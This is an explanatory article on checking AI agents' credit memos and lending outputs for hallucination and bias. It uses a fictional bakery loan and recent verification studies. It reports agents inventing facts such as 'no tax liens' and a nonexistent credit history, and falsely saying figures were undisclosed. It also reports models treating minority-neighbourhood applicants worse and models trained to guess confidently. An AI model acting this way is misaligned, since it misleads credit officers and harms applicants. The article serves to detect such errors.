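# Checking AI Agent Outputs for Hallucination and Bias in Banking and Credit

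## What is checked in a lender's AI output

Banks and other lenders now use AI agents for part of their credit work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, databases or calculators. It is usually built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate new text. Lenders check agents' output mainly for hallucination and bias. A hallucination is a statement that the agent's sources contradict or do not support. Bias is a difference in treatment associated with an applicant's race, sex or another legally protected trait.

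The European Central Bank's banking supervision arm reported in February 2026 that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision already use AI, though that figure covers every kind of AI, not only agents. Marcus Chromik says in an interview for McKinsey's *The future is agentic* that agents at Deutsche Bank help draft the analyses that credit officers work from. Financial analysis and business-model risk assessment were among the first uses the bank considered.

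### What an agent produces, and what could prove it wrong

*Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that pull figures from tax forms, bank statements and pay stubs, put a company's accounts into a standard layout (bankers call this spreading), and explain things to applicants in plain language. The systems also draft credit memos, which set out a borrower's finances and the case for or against a loan. The language model can do all of this alongside the lender's credit-scoring model, without replacing it. The paper distinguishes assistants from agents by how much of the job they finish. An assistant drafts or recommends, while an agent performs a sequence of actions toward an objective.

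Each output needs a reference source, meaning the document, table or record that a checker can hold it against.

| What the agent produces | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| Figures from a tax form, bank statement or pay stub | The same line of the original document |
| A credit memo | The loan file, the lender's credit policy, and a fresh calculation from the file's figures |
| A recommended decision | The credit policy, applied to the correct figures |
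| The wording of a denial notice | The record of what actually drove the decision |
| An answer to a customer | The product's terms and the customer's account record |

An extracted figure is easy to check because the checker needs only one line of one page. A memo may rest on material from outside the borrower's file. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, a 2025 paper, lists chatbots that retrieve and summarise third-party research for credit memos, and anyone checking such a memo needs that research too. Recommendations are harder to check because two competent officers can read the same file and disagree. Comparing a recommendation with the lender's policy can show that it broke a rule, but not that it was unwise. A denial notice, which US law requires, can give a reason that is true of the applicant but is still the wrong one. For example, the notice may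 say "debt too high for income" when something else drove the refusal.

How much checking an output needs depends on the consequences of an error. In a November framework for bank examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, suggests ranking AI uses by their potential consequences rather than their technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal papers.

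### A bakery asks for a loan

In a fictional example, a bakery applies to a bank for a loan. Its revenue was $2.2 million in 2024 and $2.4 million in 2025. It has $312,000 a year available for debt payments and owes $240,000 a year. One customer brings in 38% of its revenue. An agent reads the file and drafts a memo with five claims. A claim is the smallest statement in an output that can be true or false by itself.

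| Claim in the draft memo | What the reference source shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 9% | $2.2 million to $2.4 million, a rise of 9.1% | Supported |
| Debt service coverage is 1.45 | $312,000 ÷ $240,000 = 1.30 | Contradicted |
| The policy minimum for coverage is 1.25 | The bank's credit policy sets 1.25 | Supported |
| There are no tax liens | The file contains nothing on liens | Unverifiable |
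| No customer exceeds 10% of revenue | One customer accounts for 38% | Contradicted |

The debt service coverage ratio is the cash available to pay debt in a year divided by the debt payments due that year. A tax lien is the tax authority's claim on a borrower's property for unpaid tax.

A claim is supported when the source backs it, contradicted when the source conflicts with it, and unverifiable when the source settles the matter neither way. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are contradicted or unverifiable, here three of five, or 60%. (Real memos do far better; the bakery's is short so that every kind of verdict fits in it.)

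The loan meets the bank's policy with or without the coverage error, because 1.30 and 1.45 both exceed the 1.25 minimum. But the error would change what a credit officer thinks of the loan. At 1.45, the bakery would have $48,000 a year above the minimum. It actually has $12,000, and a single customer accounts for about $912,000 of its sales. A reviewer who checked only whether the loan met the policy would miss both errors.

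Not everyone would call the lien claim a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for claims that are false against the chosen reference, and labels claims the reference cannot settle "unknown". By that definition, the bakery memo has two hallucinations. Other researchers are stricter. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats claims that no available source can verify as fabrication, and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts an unsupported statement as a hallucination even if it turns out to be correct. The grading instructions in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), written for summaries of financial texts, also include any claim that the source contradicts or does not support. The stricter rule makes more sense for credit work because a loan officer who reads "no tax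 liens" will assume that somebody searched for them.

The choice of which claims to count as errors can reverse a ranking of AI agents. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos about 30 public companies from the companies' filings and related disclosures. They then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each with an automatic verifier. They count a claim as an error only if the documents directly contradict it. By that measure, the agents' error rates range from 1.17% to 1.77%, and OpenAI's Codex has the highest. If claims the verifier could not resolve are also counted, the rates rise to between 7% and 12%, and Codex has the lowest. Neither measure includes the many partly verified claims, where the documents support the main statement but not every detail.

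The error rate per claim also does not show how many memos contain an error. Between 37% and 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If each of *n* claims were wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a memo would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Codex, with about 63 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.77%, that is roughly two thirds. The observed share was 37% because Codex's errors clustered, with about three in each flawed memo. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they rechecked, so the verifier's own mistakes explain little of this.

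### Faithful to the file, or true

An AI agent's output is faithful if it agrees with the documents the agent received, and factually accurate if it agrees with real-world facts. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. This answer is factually accurate but unfaithful, because it contradicts the passage.

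In lending, the more dangerous mismatch is a memo that is faithful to the loan file but false. If the bakery's owner had padded the accounts, a memo that repeated the $2.4 million would be one. Checking a memo against the loan file tests only faithfulness, so it won't catch errors or fraud in the file itself. Luo and colleagues give the same warning about their own labels, where "verified" means consistent with the official documents they selected.

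Even faithfulness is undefined until the lender makes some choices. Liu and colleagues ask anyone who measures hallucination to specify the reference, the part of it available to the model, and a rule for conflicts between sources. The conflict rule matters a good deal to a lender because a borrower's tax return and accounts often give different figures for the same year. Unless the bank has decided which one prevails, two careful checkers can reach opposite verdicts on the same claim.

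Researchers use the terms for types of hallucination inconsistently. An "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the material given to the model. "Extrinsic" has two meanings. In research on summaries, it describes statements that cannot be verified from the source, while *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such inconsistency a significant obstacle to measuring hallucination. Two vendors may therefore count different things, so anyone comparing their hallucination rates first needs to know what each one counted.

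### Why models hallucinate

A language model learns in two stages, and Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both. During pretraining, the model fits the patterns in a huge body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, for instance. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three tries. They prove that, for such facts, the error rate of a model that fits its training text well should be at least about the share of those facts that appear in the text exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

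A small company's accounts are an extreme case because they normally appear in no training text, so the facts in the bakery memo have to come from the file. Where the file has a gap, the model may fill it with a statement that is common in credit memos, such as "there are no tax liens."

Post-training, the second stage, is supposed to curb this, but the way developers score models works against it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth gave partial credit. When "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one earns one, so answering raises the expected score only if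 the model is more than 90% sure. Human raters add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings steer post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. Training a model toward such agreement is a problem when it drafts for a loan officer who wants the deal.

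*The System Hallucination Scale* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination across all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise answered "I don't know". The two results are compatible because the proof counts any departure from the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The second result is more useful to a lender, because an agent that is allowed to leave the lien line blank can do so instead of inventing an entry.

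### Bias

Bias in a credit output is a difference in decision, price, wording or stated reasons that correlates with a protected trait or a proxy for it. A neighbourhood or first name can be a proxy for race, for example. The checker has to compare outputs for different applicants, ideally ones who differ only in the trait or its proxy, because checking one memo against one file can't reveal bias.

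In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 8,373 real US mortgage applications twice each, once with the original neighbourhood's minority share and relative income and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The fourth, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of decisions alone would have passed it. But when it denied both versions, it usually listed more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood one. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it listed 3.47 reasons on average, compared with 2.56 for the mostly White version. All four models are small, and they may have relied more on the neighbourhood because the prompts lacked credit scores.

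A model could also approve two applicants but be much closer to refusing one of them. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests for this by checking both the approval decision and the margin by which the model favours one answer over the other, using applicants' names to signal race.

Accuracy and bias vary independently. Two versions of the bakery's application might differ only in the neighbourhood. If the agent mentions the 38% customer in only one memo, every sentence in both memos can be true, yet only one applicant has to answer for the risk. If it reports coverage of 1.45 in both, it makes the same mistake for both applicants, so the output is inaccurate but unbiased. An output can also be both inaccurate and biased. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, one model, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, cited credit history as a reason for denial although the prompt contained none. It did so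 significantly more often for the minority-neighbourhood version in 7 of the 15 combinations of state and group tested. For Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, the share was 52.6%, against 45.9% for the comparison version. Checking those reasons against the application would expose the invented credit history in both versions, but only comparing the versions shows which applicants it affects more often.

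### Measuring a detector

A hallucination rate measures the agent's performance, but the detectors that flag probable errors, whether human or automatic, also need evaluation. A detector's recall is the share of all real errors that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. On the bakery memo, a detector that looks only for contradictions would flag the coverage ratio and the customer claim but miss the liens, so its precision would be 100% and its recall two thirds.

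F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.80. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the detector flags. Suppose a detector checks 100 claims, 10 of them errors, and flags 12, 8 of them errors. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 67% and its F1 is 0.73. It flagged 4 of the 90 correct claims, so its false alarm rate is 4.4%.

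Precision and F1 depend on how common errors are. If the same detector checked 1,000 claims with only 20 errors among them, close to the rate of contradicted claims in the investment memos, its recall and false alarm rate could stay the same while its precision and F1 fell. It would catch 16 errors and wrongly flag about 44 correct claims. Precision would drop to 27% and F1 to 0.40, and a reviewer would have to check nearly three false alarms for each real error it caught.

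## Splitting an output into claims and checking each against the loan file

In the bakery memo, the five claims were already separated and matched to the right pages of the file. A real memo is several pages of prose and tables, and its evidence may be anywhere in a stack of tax returns, accounts and bank statements. To check the memo, a person or a program splits the text into claims, restores the context each claim needs, decides what kind of claim it is, finds the evidence, runs a suitable test, and records a verdict with a citation. A mistake in an early step usually carries through to the verdict.

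### Origins in FActScore and SAFE

*FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) introduced the method for checking AI-written biographies. It splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen knowledge source. The text's score is the share of its facts that the source supports. The bakery memo would score 2 out of 5, or 40%.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source never conflicts with itself. None of these assumptions holds for loan files. A wrong coverage ratio, for example, matters far more than a wrong street number. The score also ignores omissions. If the bakery memo dropped its false sentence about customers, its score would rise from 40% to 50%, but the credit officer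 would still not know about the customer who brings in 38% of revenue.

Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE extracts claims, rewrites vague references such as "it" or "the company", and drops claims irrelevant to the question. It then searches the web for evidence on each remaining claim. There is little on the web about a private bakery's debts, so a lender would search the loan file instead.

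*VeriScore* (2024) argued that the relevance filter threw away many checkable claims. Its system extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and it reads the surrounding sentences as it does so, which removes the need for a separate rewriting step. Another successor, FaStFact, aims at speed. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), it runs fewer searches by first settling some claims on confidence alone. That may be acceptable for trivia, but in lending it would lose much of the benefit of checking, because a model can be confident about a figure that isn't in the loan file.

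FActScore and SAFE also treat all claims alike. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) point out in *FinGround* that such methods cannot verify "gross margin was 62.4%" against the cells of a table. Most of the features added by the financial systems of 2026 are meant to address this limitation.

### Splitting the text and restoring context

A single verdict on a whole sentence can hide differences among its claims. Suppose the memo says, "Revenue rose 9% to $2.4 million, lifting coverage to 1.45, well above the policy minimum." This sentence makes at least five claims: revenue rose 9%, it reached $2.4 million, coverage is 1.45, revenue growth caused the improvement in coverage, and coverage exceeds the minimum. The two revenue figures are right, but the coverage figure is wrong. There may be no evidence for or against the causal claim. Coverage does exceed the minimum, even though the stated ratio is wrong.

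This happened in a memo about Home Depot from the study by Luo and colleagues, where the software left five figures in one claim. The verifier matched three of them and labelled the claim "partially verified", so a reader of the verdict would not know which two figures still needed checking.

Splitting too finely, on the other hand, can remove a condition that a claim depends on, as when "Coverage would be 1.45 if the landlord deferred the rent" becomes "coverage would be 1.45". *TriQua* (2026) describes a framework called Claimify that checks whether the original text entails each extracted claim, whether each claim makes sense by itself, and whether the claims together cover the original content. Extraction is now fairly dependable, at least on company reports. When Luo and colleagues audited 500 extracted claims by hand, all 500 preserved the memo's meaning, 96% had the right boundaries,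 and the software had assigned the right claim type to 91%.

Restoring context is harder. "It rose 9%" has to become "the bakery's revenue rose 9% between 2024 and 2025" before anyone can look it up. A number needs an entity, a period and a unit, and often a precise definition of what it measures. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three AI agents 540 questions about US company filings and checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right thing. One question asked how many shares of a games company the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in the filing but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

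Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account". It accounted for between 67.5% and 81.8% of each agent's failing claims, and the agents included Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models have this weakness too. Other examples involved the wrong unit or period. Claude turned $542 into "$0.54 million", and DeepSeek reported a debt figure from a first-quarter report as the year-end balance. A checker that only searched the file for matching digits would pass many of these errors. The same thing could easily happen in small-business lending. If the bakery's owner holds the building through a second company, the memo might credit that company's rental income to the bakery.

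The agents in this study had only a basic keyword search tool. In a separate test, six searches retrieved all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions. Some of the errors therefore come from poor search, and an agent with better tools might make fewer of them.

### Classifying the claim and finding its evidence

The type of claim determines the test. Guo and colleagues sort financial claims into six types, shown here with examples from a credit memo.

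| Type of claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue was $2.4 million in 2025 | Match the figure to a table cell |
| Temporal | The lease expires in 2031 | Match the date or period |
| Entity-attribute | The owner guarantees the loan | Match the person or company and the role |
| Comparative | Revenue rose 9% | Recalculate from both periods |
| Regulatory | The policy minimum for coverage is 1.25 | Look up the rule |
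| Computational | Debt service coverage is 1.45 | Rebuild the formula and recalculate |

In tests, six claim types scored 4.3 F1 points higher than three, while ten types brought no significant further gain. The scheme was designed for questions about public companies, so a lender would have to adapt it. For instance, the regulatory type would need to include the bank's own credit policy, and the claim "there are no tax liens" doesn't fit well into any of the types.

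Luo and colleagues label opinions such as "the investment view is constructive" as not applicable, because no document could confirm or contradict them. Between 8% and 19% of the claims in their memos received that label. The share is probably at least as high in credit memos, which contain statements such as "management is experienced" and "the risk is acceptable". Lenders would benefit from showing the label to readers, who may otherwise assume that every claim on a page with no red marks has been confirmed.

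The next step is to search the loan file for evidence about each claim. Much of the file is tables, and a program that splits a table into separate pieces of text loses the link between each number and its heading. Guo and colleagues found that 23% of citations to table cells pointed to the wrong cell unless the software kept each table's rows and columns together.

The search usually returns several candidates, so the checker must pick the passage or cell that concerns the same thing as the claim, a step called alignment. Before comparing any numbers, the verifier used by Luo and colleagues checks that the claim and evidence match on company, period, definition, accounting basis, scope, unit and source version. If any of these differ, the verifier has found the wrong evidence, which does not make the claim false. The researchers still caught it testing a quarterly figure against a full-year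 one.

FinGround uses a trained model to match claims to passages, processing each claim and candidate passage together. It reached an F1 of 87.2% on held-out pairs, compared with 70.1% for taking the top result of a keyword search, but it still matches many claims to the wrong evidence.

Once the checker has the evidence, the test may be simple. It compares a copied figure directly with the source and recalculates a computed one. For prose, an entailment model, trained to predict whether one text follows from another, can assess whether the passage supports the claim. The checker should record the verdict with the exact location of the evidence. Analysts who tried FinGround strongly preferred citations to a table, row and column over citations to a paragraph, because they could confirm them in seconds rather than minutes.

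### When sources conflict

FActScore assumes that sources agree, but in most credit work they soon conflict. Suppose the bakery's accountant later corrects 2024 revenue from $2.2 million to $2.1 million. Growth to $2.4 million then changes from 9.1% to 14.3%, so the original accounts support "revenue rose 9%" and the restated ones contradict it. The lender's rule for such conflicts has to rank the sources before checking starts.

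When figures have been restated, FinGround uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict. This is a sensible default, but it can fail when a later filing adds to the earlier one instead of replacing it. Zhu and colleagues describe two kinds of amendment to the reports in which US investment managers list their holdings. A restatement replaces the earlier rows, while an amendment for new holdings only adds to them. A program that treated every amendment as a replacement would delete most of the portfolio. Similarly, a corrected tax return in a loan file replaces the old figures, but a late schedule of equipment debt adds to the figures already in the file.

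Restatements also cause false alarms. They accounted for 31% of FinGround's, because both the old and the new figure remain in the documents.

It also matters who prepared the figures. Luo and colleagues instructed their agents to rely first on a company's quarterly and annual filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, then on its earnings releases, then on its presentations, and last on transcripts of its calls with investors. Annual filings contain audited accounts, while presentations and calls give management's own description of the business. A lender could adapt this order by placing audited statements above the owner's spreadsheet. It is less obvious whether a tax return should outrank unaudited accounts, and the bank should settle that in its policy rather than leave it to the agent.

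A ranking of sources should apply only to figures that measure the same thing over the same period. Audited accounts for December and management figures for the following March do not conflict, and the March figures may be the first sign that the business is in trouble. A checker that ranks sources before it aligns periods may discard the March figures because management figures rank below audited accounts.

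Policies need dates as well. If the bank raised its minimum coverage from 1.20 to 1.25 in January, the old and new policies may be identical except for that number, and a text search can't reliably pick the right one. Zhu and colleagues faced a similar problem with executive pay plans that exist in several versions, and used the version in force at the end of the fiscal year. For a loan, the natural choice is the policy in force on the date of the decision. The bank can store the effective dates with each policy and remove expired versions before searching.

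Dates matter for evidence too, especially when someone reviews an old decision. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each document an agent cites was already public on the date in question. A lender could apply the same test to its file, so that a reviewer does not fault or excuse a 2025 memo because of accounts that arrived in 2026.

However the sources are ranked, the checker should record any conflict between them as well as the figure that takes precedence. A credit officer would want to know about a $200,000 gap between a borrower's accounts and tax return, whichever figure the memo used.

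### When the search finds nothing

When a search returns no evidence, either the file does not contain the answer or the search missed it. Neither is a reason to believe the claim. Guo and colleagues therefore label such claims unverifiable and search again. They write that defaulting to "supported" would "conflate evidence absence with evidence consistency".

Accepting unverifiable claims by default would let through whatever a model had invented to fill a gap in the file, such as the bakery memo's "there are no tax liens". To support that claim, the file needs the result of a lien search, with a date and the name of the business searched. If the result is missing, the reviewer should order the search. Reviewers may still be tempted to accept unverifiable claims, because most claims in a decent memo are true and a long list of exceptions is tiresome to read.

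Statements that something is missing also need a separate check. In the study by Luo and colleagues, Codex wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents. These errors made up a third of its contradicted claims. In the Home Depot memo, Codex reported comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the company's earnings release gave it as 0.8%. A credit officer who reads "the borrower did not provide a debt schedule" may ask the borrower for one that is already in the loan file.

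FinVerify, a program by Guan and colleagues, accepts a claim only if it passes every applicable check. It rejects a claim when a check proves a violation and abstains when the evidence is insufficient. A failure reported by a trained text model counts only as a reason to abstain, because the model may be wrong.

The rule stops most wrong answers, but it also stops more than half of the correct ones. The researchers tried it on 357 multi-step financial answers, of which 190 were wrong. FinVerify accepted 21 of the wrong answers, while an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output) accepted 120. Of the 167 correct answers, FinVerify accepted 69, rejected 65 and abstained on 33, while the judge accepted 155. The comparison favors FinVerify, because the judge could not see the underlying filing tables and the researchers designed FinVerify's checks around those same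 190 errors. A lender that adopted such a rule could be much more confident in the answers that passed, but its staff would have to recheck many correct ones.

### Recomputing a figure

Many of the most important numbers in a credit memo appear nowhere in the loan file, because the agent calculated them. The checker has to identify the formula, fetch the inputs, redo the calculation, and check that the result matches the memo's figure, allowing for rounding.

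Guan and colleagues' error analysis suggests that rerunning the agent's own calculation is not enough. They had a language model sort the 190 wrong answers by the earliest cause of the error. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence caused 76%, and a wrong definition, formula or interpretation caused another 17%. Only two errors, about 1%, came from arithmetic or accounting identities. No person validated the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain. In one case, an agent asked how significant one of Caterpillar's segments was divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. The division was correct, but the agent should have used the revenue of all reportable segments, which it had also retrieved and which gives 17.5%.

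So the checker has to choose the formula and the operands without relying on the agent. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, set out a procedure for this. Their program looks for a formula first in the question itself, then in the relationships between line items that a company declares in its filing, then in a list of standard financial definitions, and finally in the text of the filing. If it finds no clear formula, it abstains. It takes each operand from the filed data, even if the language model read a different number there, and hands the formula and values to a solver, a program that tests whether a set of equations can all hold at once. With operands *x*, formula *f*, the memo's figure *v* and tolerance *τ*, the claim passes if

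|*f*(*x*) − *v*| ≤ *τ*

For the bakery, the bank's credit policy supplies the formula and the loan file supplies the operands.

| Step | Bakery's coverage ratio |
|---|---|
| Claim | Debt service coverage is 1.45 |
| Formula | Cash available ÷ debt payments due |
| Operands from the file | $312,000 and $240,000 |
| Recalculated value | 1.30 |
| Difference | 0.15 |
| Tolerance | 0.005, half of the last decimal place |
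| Verdict | Contradicted |

The checker can also work backwards from the claimed ratio. Coverage of 1.45 would require $348,000 in cash, $36,000 more than the file shows, so a reviewer could look for an item of about that size that the agent counted twice or should have left out. FinGround's users valued explanations of the specific conflict more than any other feature.

The error at the bakery is large but does not change whether the loan meets the policy, whereas a much smaller error could. Suppose the cash available were $297,600. Coverage would be 297,600 ÷ 240,000 = 1.24, just under the minimum of 1.25, and the bakery would be $2,400 a year short. If the memo gave coverage as 1.27, it would be off by only 2.4%, but the loan would appear to pass when it fails. A careful reader would probably not notice, because 1.27 is a plausible number for this business.

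Whether the figure passes then depends on the tolerance. FinGround allows a difference of 0.5% either way, so it would accept anything from about 1.234 to 1.246 and flag 1.27. Hall and colleagues allow half a unit in the last reported digit, which for a ratio with two decimals means 1.235 to 1.245, so 1.27 fails again. A tolerance of 5% would accept 1.27.

A tolerance can also be so tight that it rejects correct figures. A memo that rounds revenue of $2,430,000 to $2.4 million is right, even though the two numbers differ by 1.2%. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) handles this by rounding both numbers to the precision of the less precise one before comparing them.

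Rounding can make a loan appear to meet the minimum when it doesn't. With $299,040 in cash, coverage is 1.246. A memo that rounds this to 1.25 is accurate by any of these standards, but the loan is below the minimum. The checker should therefore compare its own unrounded ratio with the policy minimum, not the memo's figure.

The check can also fail because of how a term is defined. "Cash available", for example, may or may not include the money the owner takes out of the business. If the bakery's $312,000 included $24,000 of these drawings and the policy required the bank to deduct them, coverage would be 288,000 ÷ 240,000 = 1.20. A checker that used a textbook formula would wrongly confirm 1.30. The lender's policy therefore has to come first in the ranking of formulas.

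How well recomputation works depends heavily on the data. Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on 600 questions about filings from 28 US companies. The filings label each figure in a machine-readable format called XBRL. VeriFin accepted none of the 92 wrong answers, while the four comparison methods accepted between 6 and all 92. FinVerify did almost as well on similar questions, but its advantage shrank on two sets of questions that came with only a passage and a table. On one of those sets, 89.0% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 83.9% of all answers.

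A bakery's loan file has no XBRL labels, so the second result is the better guide for small-business lending. The lender must first extract the figures from tax returns and statements. If the software misreads $240,000 as $210,000, the recalculation will give the wrong result even though its arithmetic is correct, so someone has to confirm the extracted figures before the lender can rely on it.

### FinGround

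Guo and colleagues published FinGround, a system that combines most of these steps, in April 2026 with unusually detailed measurements. It searches text and tables, splits an answer into claims of the six types, checks each by the method for its type, and rewrites the claims that fail. For computed figures, it has a library of 47 formula templates. The researchers trained a much smaller model on 3,200 examples labeled by GPT-4o, which reduced the cost to about $0.003 per question.

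The detector scored an F1 of 91.4% (precision 92.7%, recall 90.2%) on 1,200 answers that financial experts had labelled claim by claim. The general methods scored 72.8% to 79.1%. Part of that lead comes from training on financial examples. When the researchers gave two of the rival methods some financial data too, the gap narrowed to 10 to 12 points, and they project a gap of 5 to 8 points with equal amounts of data.

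FinGround's final answers also contained fewer hallucinations than those of competing systems. Better search alone can reduce hallucinations, so the researchers gave the competing systems the same search results. On FinQA, a set of questions about company earnings reports, FinGround's hallucination rate was 3.6%, 68% lower than the 11.3% of the best competitor, GPT-4o reasoning step by step. The share of correct answers did not improve (75.1% for FinGround and 75.8% for GPT-4o), evidently because removing a false claim does not always replace it with the right one.

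The detector is weakest on small numerical errors. On 50 claims with a wrong value within 5% of the true one, recall fell to 71.4%. The memo that gives 1.27 instead of 1.24 contains one such error, although recalculation should catch it if the checker identifies the ratio as a computed figure and finds the right operands. Stricter numerical thresholds caught 89% of these errors but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say people should verify every number when small errors have material consequences. Such cases surely include any ratio close to a policy limit.

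Rewriting a failed claim can introduce a new error, as happened in 4.1% of 300 rewritten claims. In one example, the original answer gave the improvement in a company's operating margin as 3.2 percentage points, and the correction changed it to 1.2, but the true figure was 1.1. The risk grows when an answer needs several repairs. The researchers estimate, from a small sample, that 14.3% of answers needing three or more would contain a new error. FinGround can also remove failed claims without replacing them. For a credit memo, it would be safer still to leave the claim in place with a visible flag, so the officer can see both what the agent wrote and what the file shows.

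The researchers also ran a four-week pilot with 24 analysts at one financial firm, who asked the system 1,847 questions about 43 company filings. Twenty of the analysts rated it at least 4 out of 5 for practical acceptability. The pilot had no control group, so it cannot show whether the analysts made fewer mistakes or worked faster with the system.

Its error rate is also hard to interpret. The paper reports a false negative rate of 3.8%, based on 27 hallucinations that the system missed and the analysts noticed. But 27 out of 1,847 questions is 1.5%. A rate of 3.8% would require a total of about 710, which the paper doesn't mention. That total might be the number of real hallucinations, the usual denominator for a miss rate. The 27 also exclude any hallucinations that the analysts missed. More than half of the 27 involved computed figures whose operands the search had failed to retrieve.

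The reported miss rate was 5.2% for scanned or oddly formatted filings, against 3.1% for clean ones. Small borrowers' files contain many bad scans. All the documents were US filings in English, and the test answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. F1 fell by three to four points on answers from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models are old, and the errors of a 2026 agent may be subtler.

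### How often models misread financial documents

In 2023, Islam and colleagues released FinanceBench, a set of questions about public companies' filings. Only 150 of its 10,231 questions are public, according to *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), and most later studies use those. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that the filings behind them average 143 pages. Even with a search tool, GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of the questions testers gave it.

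By 2025 the best models could read tables quite well. In the FAITH test, Zhang, Fu and their co-authors hid numbers in the commentary of companies' annual reports and asked models to restore them from the tables and nearby text. Claude Sonnet 4 got 95.6% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9%, while many smaller models got fewer than half. Models often got the scale wrong, for example by writing $150 for $150 million. Correcting that error alone would have raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the numbers themselves from 37.0% to 57.7%.

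Calculations with several steps were harder, although the main test had only ten of them, too few for a reliable score. One resembled credit work. A fund had bought a 90% interest in a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre, and the models had to work out how much the fund invested. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked the mortgage, took 90% of the price and answered $55.9 million. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly. A table showed $7.2 million of debt as the fund's 18.1% share, which implies total debt of about $39.7 million. Subtracting that from the price leaves $22.4 million of equity, and 90% of it is $20.2 million.

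These scores are now out of date. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, August 2026) reports that recent models have little room left to improve on tests of extracting financial data, and by its measure of difficulty, every FinanceBench question is easy. The paper's benchmark sets 220 research tasks and grades each answer against a checklist written by financial experts. Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% of the criteria on average, the most of any general model tested with a standard set of tools. A system from Samaya AI, the company that built the benchmark, met 56.0%. Answers lose credit for omissions as well as errors, so these scores can't be read as error rates. They do suggest that incomplete analysis is now a bigger problem than misread tables, and checking claims one by one doesn't catch omissions.

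Models still make rare numerical errors in long documents. In the investment memos that Luo and colleagues studied, fewer than 2% of claims were contradicted. Wrong numbers accounted for between 61% and 88% of those, depending on the agent.

None of these tests uses small borrowers' tax returns or bank statements, so a lender cannot use them to measure its own error rate. It could build its own test with FAITH's method, which also works on private documents. The lender would take credit memos that its staff have already verified, hide a figure in each, and ask the agent to restore it from the loan file. It should expect to discard many of the figures it considers hiding, because when experts examined 1,124 figures from annual reports for FAITH, they found that the tables and surrounding text were enough to determine only 300.

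## Judging whether a passage supports a claim

A lender can recalculate the bakery's coverage and find that it is 1.30, not 1.45, but can't check most sentences in a credit memo with arithmetic. To check a claim such as "no customer exceeds 10% of revenue", a person or a program has to read a passage from the loan file and decide whether the claim follows from it. Lenders can automate that decision with an entailment model or an LLM judge.

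### Entailment models

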